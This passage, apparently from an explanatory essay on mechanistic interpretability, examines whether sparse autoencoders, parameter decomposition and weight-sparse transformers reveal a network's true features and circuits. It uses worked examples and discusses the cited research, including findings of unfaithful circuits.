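The prior for a modular explanation should therefore depend on how the network was made and on what "modular" means. If a densely connected network was trained with dropout, we can reasonably expect its weights to cluster slightly more than chance. It is a much stronger claim that the network has parts with recognisable jobs that a researcher can change independently, and ordinary training gives little reason to assume this. A task that divides naturally, or a penalty on connections, should raise the probability somewhat. The evolved skull should hardly affect it, because almost no network in use was made that way.

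Suppose a researcher gives the stronger claim a probability of 20 percent for a newly examined network. If modular and entangled networks do the task equally well, high accuracy should leave that probability unchanged. The researcher then alters one proposed part. Suppose the chance that only the predicted feature changes is 80 percent in a modular network and 10 percent in an entangled one. If only that feature changes, the probability of the stronger claim rises to 67 percent. If other features change as well, it falls to about 5 percent. These figures are invented, but when the likelihoods differ this much, one good intervention matters more than whether the researcher starts at 10 percent or 30.

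## When the method imposes simplicity: sparse dictionaries and sparse networks

The evolved skull network is orderly because of the way people bred it. Researchers who study ordinary networks often get order by using a method that can only return something simple. Some methods describe an existing network in terms of a few active parts at a time, and others train a new network with most connections missing. Either way, researchers know the result will be simple before they see it, which limits what they can conclude from its simplicity.

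### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they are awkward units of explanation. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of possible activity. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm if only a few features are active at once. GPT-2 small uses 768 numbers for each word and could represent many thousands of features this way.

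A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. An encoder turns the network's activity $x$ into a long list $f$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the activity:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Together the features form a dictionary, whose size the researcher chooses in advance. Training then reduces

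$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

where $S(f)$ grows with the number or strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error is worth accepting for a sparser list. Researchers really want features that people can understand, but nobody can measure that cheaply during training, so sparsity takes its place.

### Counting active features and counting bits

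Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use a small model to show how this substitute can go wrong. Suppose 20 percent of the nouns in a text are plural and 20 percent name animals, independently, so 4 percent are plural animals. One dictionary has two features, "plural" and "animal". Another has three that never occur together: "plural animal", "other plural" and "singular animal". Both can reconstruct the activity equally well, because the direction for "plural animal" can be the sum of the directions for the other two.

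The first dictionary has 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 active features per noun on average, and the second has 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.36. A researcher who minimises active features will therefore choose the second, in which no single feature means "plural". If the nouns fell into ten topics, "plural" could split into ten features. Researchers call this feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention dictionaries with dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

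They propose counting bits instead. A feature that is active with probability $p$ takes

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per noun to report. The table compares the two dictionaries when plural animals are as rare as chance implies, and when they make up 15 percent of nouns.

| | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent plural animals: active features | 0.40 | 0.36 |
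| 4 percent plural animals: bits | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 15 percent plural animals: active features | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 15 percent plural animals: bits | 1.44 | 1.18 |

Counting active features always favours splitting. Counting bits favours it only when the combination is common enough to deserve a feature of its own.

This advantage depends on reporting each feature separately. If the sender used the fact that the three features never occur together, both dictionaries would take 1.44 bits in the first case. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate reporting so that people can understand each feature without checking which others are active. The preference for the unsplit dictionary therefore comes from a requirement about human understanding, and is not evidence about how the network stores plurals.

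For GPT-2 small, they estimate that an ordinary dictionary of 25,000 features, 65 of them active, takes about 1,405 bits per word, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers directly. A dictionary could also have one feature for every possible text of 128 words, so that only one is ever active. They estimate 13,993 bits for this, but they seem to have multiplied two quantities that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary dictionary still needs the fewest bits, though by a much smaller margin, and it loses some information that the other two methods keep.

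They also trained autoencoders of many sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest had features that looked like whole digits from the data, and the densest had features that looked like small fragments. The one that took the fewest bits had features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits can share.

### No natural size for a dictionary

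Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further.

To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained. Others improved it, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For instance, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary.

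A larger dictionary is more complete, but its features are often combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to reconstruct a dictionary's 49,152 feature directions from only 2,304 ingredients. The ingredients of a feature for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. When they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's ingredients, it picked the right feature from five candidates 73 percent of the time. However, the ingredients explained only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions. The second autoencoder also had to use about four ingredients per feature, so the method imposed some of this simplicity.

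Choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description doesn't always recover the basic features either. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary has six features, one for each colour and each shape, and two are active at a time. A larger one has a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and one is active at a time. If the combinations are equally common, reporting separately whether each feature is active takes $6H(1/3) \approx 5.5$ bits per input with the small dictionary and $9H(1/9) \approx 4.5$ with the large one. The small dictionary itself takes fewer bits to write down, but it is written down only once, so this difference matters less as the data grow.

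Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist. So whether GPT-2 small "has an Einstein feature" depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features are real, using artificial activity whose true features they knew. Each example was a list of 100 numbers, built from about 20 of 3,200 possible features. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. Yet the reconstructions explained 71 percent of the variance, which would look like reasonable success on a real model.

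The fourth design keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on every input. It recovered 43 percent of the features in this setting, and 99.9 percent when all features were equally common. A related design, which fixes only the average number of active features across inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200 in that easier setting. Imposing sparsity can therefore recover the true features when the source is sparse, but small differences in how a method imposes it can greatly change the results.

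On Gemma-2-2B, a real language model, trained autoencoders scored about the same as baselines whose random starting values stayed fixed or nearly fixed. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained autoencoder, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. One baseline was less random than "nearly fixed" suggests, because training could turn its feature directions by up to 37 degrees. That is a lot of freedom in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. But the baselines with fully frozen parts were also competitive, so good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

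### Taking the weights apart

An autoencoder describes activity, whereas the computation depends on the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed decomposing the weights themselves. Their method writes the full list of a network's weights, $\theta$, as a sum of components of the same size,

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C,$$

and trains the components to have three properties. They must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should involve little machinery, meaning few directions in few layers. Together these requirements aim at the shortest description of the mechanisms that the network uses on each input.

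Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored features in superposition, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such computations over several layers. In all three, the components matched the known mechanisms with only a small error. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes the original method as needing too much computation for practical use and being too sensitive to its settings, and introduces a version that needs less computation.

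*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the newest version of the method to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method breaks each weight matrix into pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output. It then labels each piece as necessary or unnecessary on each input. A second optimisation searches for the combination of unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage, and training penalises that damage.

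A made-up mechanism with a single weight of 1 shows why the search matters. Someone could split it into a piece of 1 for animals, a piece of 1 for other nouns, and a piece of −1 so that the three sum to 1. On an animal, keeping the first piece and removing the other two gives the correct weight. But removing only the −1 gives a weight of 2, so the split fails, while the original piece passes. The method should therefore resist feature splitting, and Bushnaq and colleagues report less of it than in transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what a layer computes.

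Many of the pieces have recognisable functions. For example, two of them interact to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". In the attention layers, a typical piece spans several heads. If the model does work this way, circuit diagrams that treat each head as a unit split some mechanisms between several units. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and its behaviour changed as they expected.

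The method assumes, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. The pieces must add up to the real weights, which rules out many false decompositions, but the same total can still be divided in endless ways. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) worry that a learned decomposition might reflect its training objective rather than the model's computation. Heimersheim helped develop the first version of the method. Successful edits are better evidence than interpretable pieces, because training the decomposition does not guarantee that edits will work.

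### When a shorter description is a better explanation

A decomposition can be short and still hard to understand. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, therefore divide the length of an explanation into two parts. The representation cost, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the number of bits needed to write down the parts and their connections. The interpretation cost, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the number needed to relate the parts to ideas that a person already has. If $M'$ is a compressed version of model $M$ that computes the same function, it gives a shorter explanation overall exactly when

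$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M).$$

This is their parsimony criterion: the saving in representation must be at least as large as the added cost of interpretation.

Their example is a network that names an animal and its colour from 64 inputs. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection. The network takes 2,096 bits as a single table of weights and 1,824 when divided into three connected parts. One of the connections carries information about the animal to the part that names the colour, which doesn't need it. Removing that connection and its eight weights saves 80 bits, bringing the total to 1,744. It also leaves a person with less to interpret, so the change passes easily. It would have failed if it had replaced a familiar part with an obscure one that took 100 extra bits to explain.

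The criterion follows from defining the total as a sum, so its practical value depends on measuring the interpretation cost, which varies from person to person. So far, researchers have mostly worked on reducing the other cost, which is safe only if the two tend to fall together.

Gauderis and colleagues identify explanatory optimism, a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, as the assumption that would make this likely. It holds, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The idea is that the regularities a network exploits are often the ones people use to understand the same task. Compression removes what is redundant and keeps those regularities, so what remains should be familiar.

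They also prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. But choosing such a code requires already knowing which models are easier to interpret. The conjecture has some support from cases such as the circles for modular addition, where a compact description used mathematics that people already knew. It could easily fail for a network that relies on a regularity nobody has a concept for, because a description that is short in terms of that regularity might be very long in terms people understand.

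### Training a sparse network

Researchers can train a network to be simple instead of searching a finished one for a simple description. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually lowering the fraction they kept from 100 percent to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

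They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still perform it well with every other unit frozen at its average activity. They computed the averages over all kinds of code, not only prompts for the same task, which makes the test stricter than the one Wang and colleagues used for the indirect object circuit. At equal task performance, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a task's circuit from the sparse model severely damaged performance on that task.

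The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to decide where to attend, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the second neuron, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

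The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the nine that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that someone could eventually find such a circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance. Circuits for other tasks are messier. In the one that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and units that they left out of their description have another 1,217.

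The bracket circuit did, however, lead to the surprising prediction that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in a hundred give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 given by one bracket in ten. The model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability.

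Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. For a fixed total size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts code less well. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves prediction, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such networks ever to match the best dense ones.

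*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the same research programme, compares these circuits with the indirect object circuit. It puts the new circuits at about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, compared with more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each in the older circuit, for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The essay concedes that the comparison is uneven, because Wang and colleagues explained a model that already existed. Gauderis and colleagues likewise put weight-sparse transformers at the far end of their scale of methods, since studying such a network does not in itself explain any other. The essay also says that every current method still scores zero on the strictest available tests of explanations.

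Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates activity between them. Training rewarded the pair for predicting code well when some layers came from one model and some from the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark, as if the string had opened with a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change concerning the ends of lines had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model holds information in a form the bridge can reach, but not that it processes the information with the same wiring.

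*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites a dense model's own weights as products of sparse factors, so it needs no second network.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

Even in a sparse network, a researcher has to search for the circuit, and the search can go wrong. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 post, repeats the work of Gao and colleagues using models trained on simple stories. It confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits when size is measured in units instead of connections, and then tests whether the models use those circuits.

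One test used a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" if the person in it had a male name and "when" if the name was female. No text would teach a model this rule. Yet the search found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 units for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". By deleting everything else, the search had created a mechanism that the original model did not have.

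Another test used sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from the first person's gender or from the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81 percent of the time on new sentences with two people of the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first person's gender. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that performed well on the original sentences, but many of those circuits used the opposite of the second person's gender and failed on the new sentences.

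These results count against the search more than against sparse training. They also apply most directly to the post's version of the search, which sets deleted units to zero. Freezing the units at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might be more faithful, but in these models it gave circuits of about 100 units for the choice between "he" and "she". A commenter on the post suggests deleting whichever combination of the other units does the most harm, a remedy borrowed from parameter decomposition.

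Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided choosing a task. For individual weights in MLP layers, they asked a language model to describe when the weight matters. They then removed the weight everywhere, restored it only where the description applied, and measured on new text how much of the lost performance came back. A description passed if restoring the weight where it applied recovered at least three quarters of the loss, restoring the weight where it did not apply recovered at most a quarter, and it applied to no more than half of the text. In two sparse models, 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training makes weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a short description of this kind.

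Removing weights after training seems to do less to simplify circuits. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from an image classifier and then trained it further to recover its accuracy. The weights became two to four times as modular, on a measure based on that of Filan and colleagues. But the circuits for recognising particular classes, such as alligators, contained slightly more units than before and shared as many units with one another. These circuits had a third to a ninth as many weights as before, but only because the whole network had fewer.

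Zhang's finding raises a question about the sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues reported, since they also counted connections in networks with few of them. The 2026 post helps answer it, because its sparse models usually had smaller circuits even when size was measured in units rather than connections. Gao and colleagues also removed far more of the weights than Zhang did. They removed them during training, so their networks had to learn a computation that fits into few connections, whereas Zhang's classifier had already learned a dense one before its weights were removed.

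Sparse features can also distort circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the kind of substitute model that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a feature in one layer can write directly to all later layers. When tested on a toy model with known mechanisms, the substitute replaced multi-step computations with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Its outputs matched the toy model's, so a researcher who checked only the outputs would have accepted an explanation with too few steps.

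### What guaranteed simplicity is worth

If an autoencoder's training fixes the number of active features at 65, the researcher will see 65 whether or not the model itself uses few features, so the count is no evidence about the model.

The same reasoning applies to a search for small circuits. Because the search can find a circuit of 30 units for the nonsense task, finding one of that size for a real task would be almost no evidence. A circuit of 10 units would be stronger evidence, because the nonsense task required three times as many. Researchers could run such controls routinely, much as they repeat an analysis on a network with random weights.

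Sparsity is also more informative when nobody trained the units to be sparse. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. A researcher still has to select the neurons for each circuit, but the explanation doesn't depend on a dictionary, and the descriptions could easily have turned out less sparse.

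In weight-sparse transformers, the missing connections are a fact about the network, so nobody has to infer them. Gao and colleagues also ran the same search on sparse and dense models, so the search alone can't explain why the sparse ones had smaller circuits. It remains uncertain whether a dense network solves the task in the same way, and there is a reason to doubt it. If a sparse network needs at least 100 times as much computation to reach the same ability, dense networks must benefit greatly from something that sparse ones lack, and superposition is an obvious candidate. Ordinary training would then push strongly away from the simple wiring found in sparse networks.

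A dense model could use the same general method as a sparse one even if its wiring differs, and the bracket circuit provides some evidence that it does. If a dense model also judges nesting by averaging over the text, it should fail on long nested lists, as Gao and colleagues observed. But long lists are hard for many reasons, so a model that uses another method might fail on them too. A better test would put irrelevant text before a short nested list. This should dilute the average just as much, but cause less trouble for a model that only fails to track nesting in long lists.
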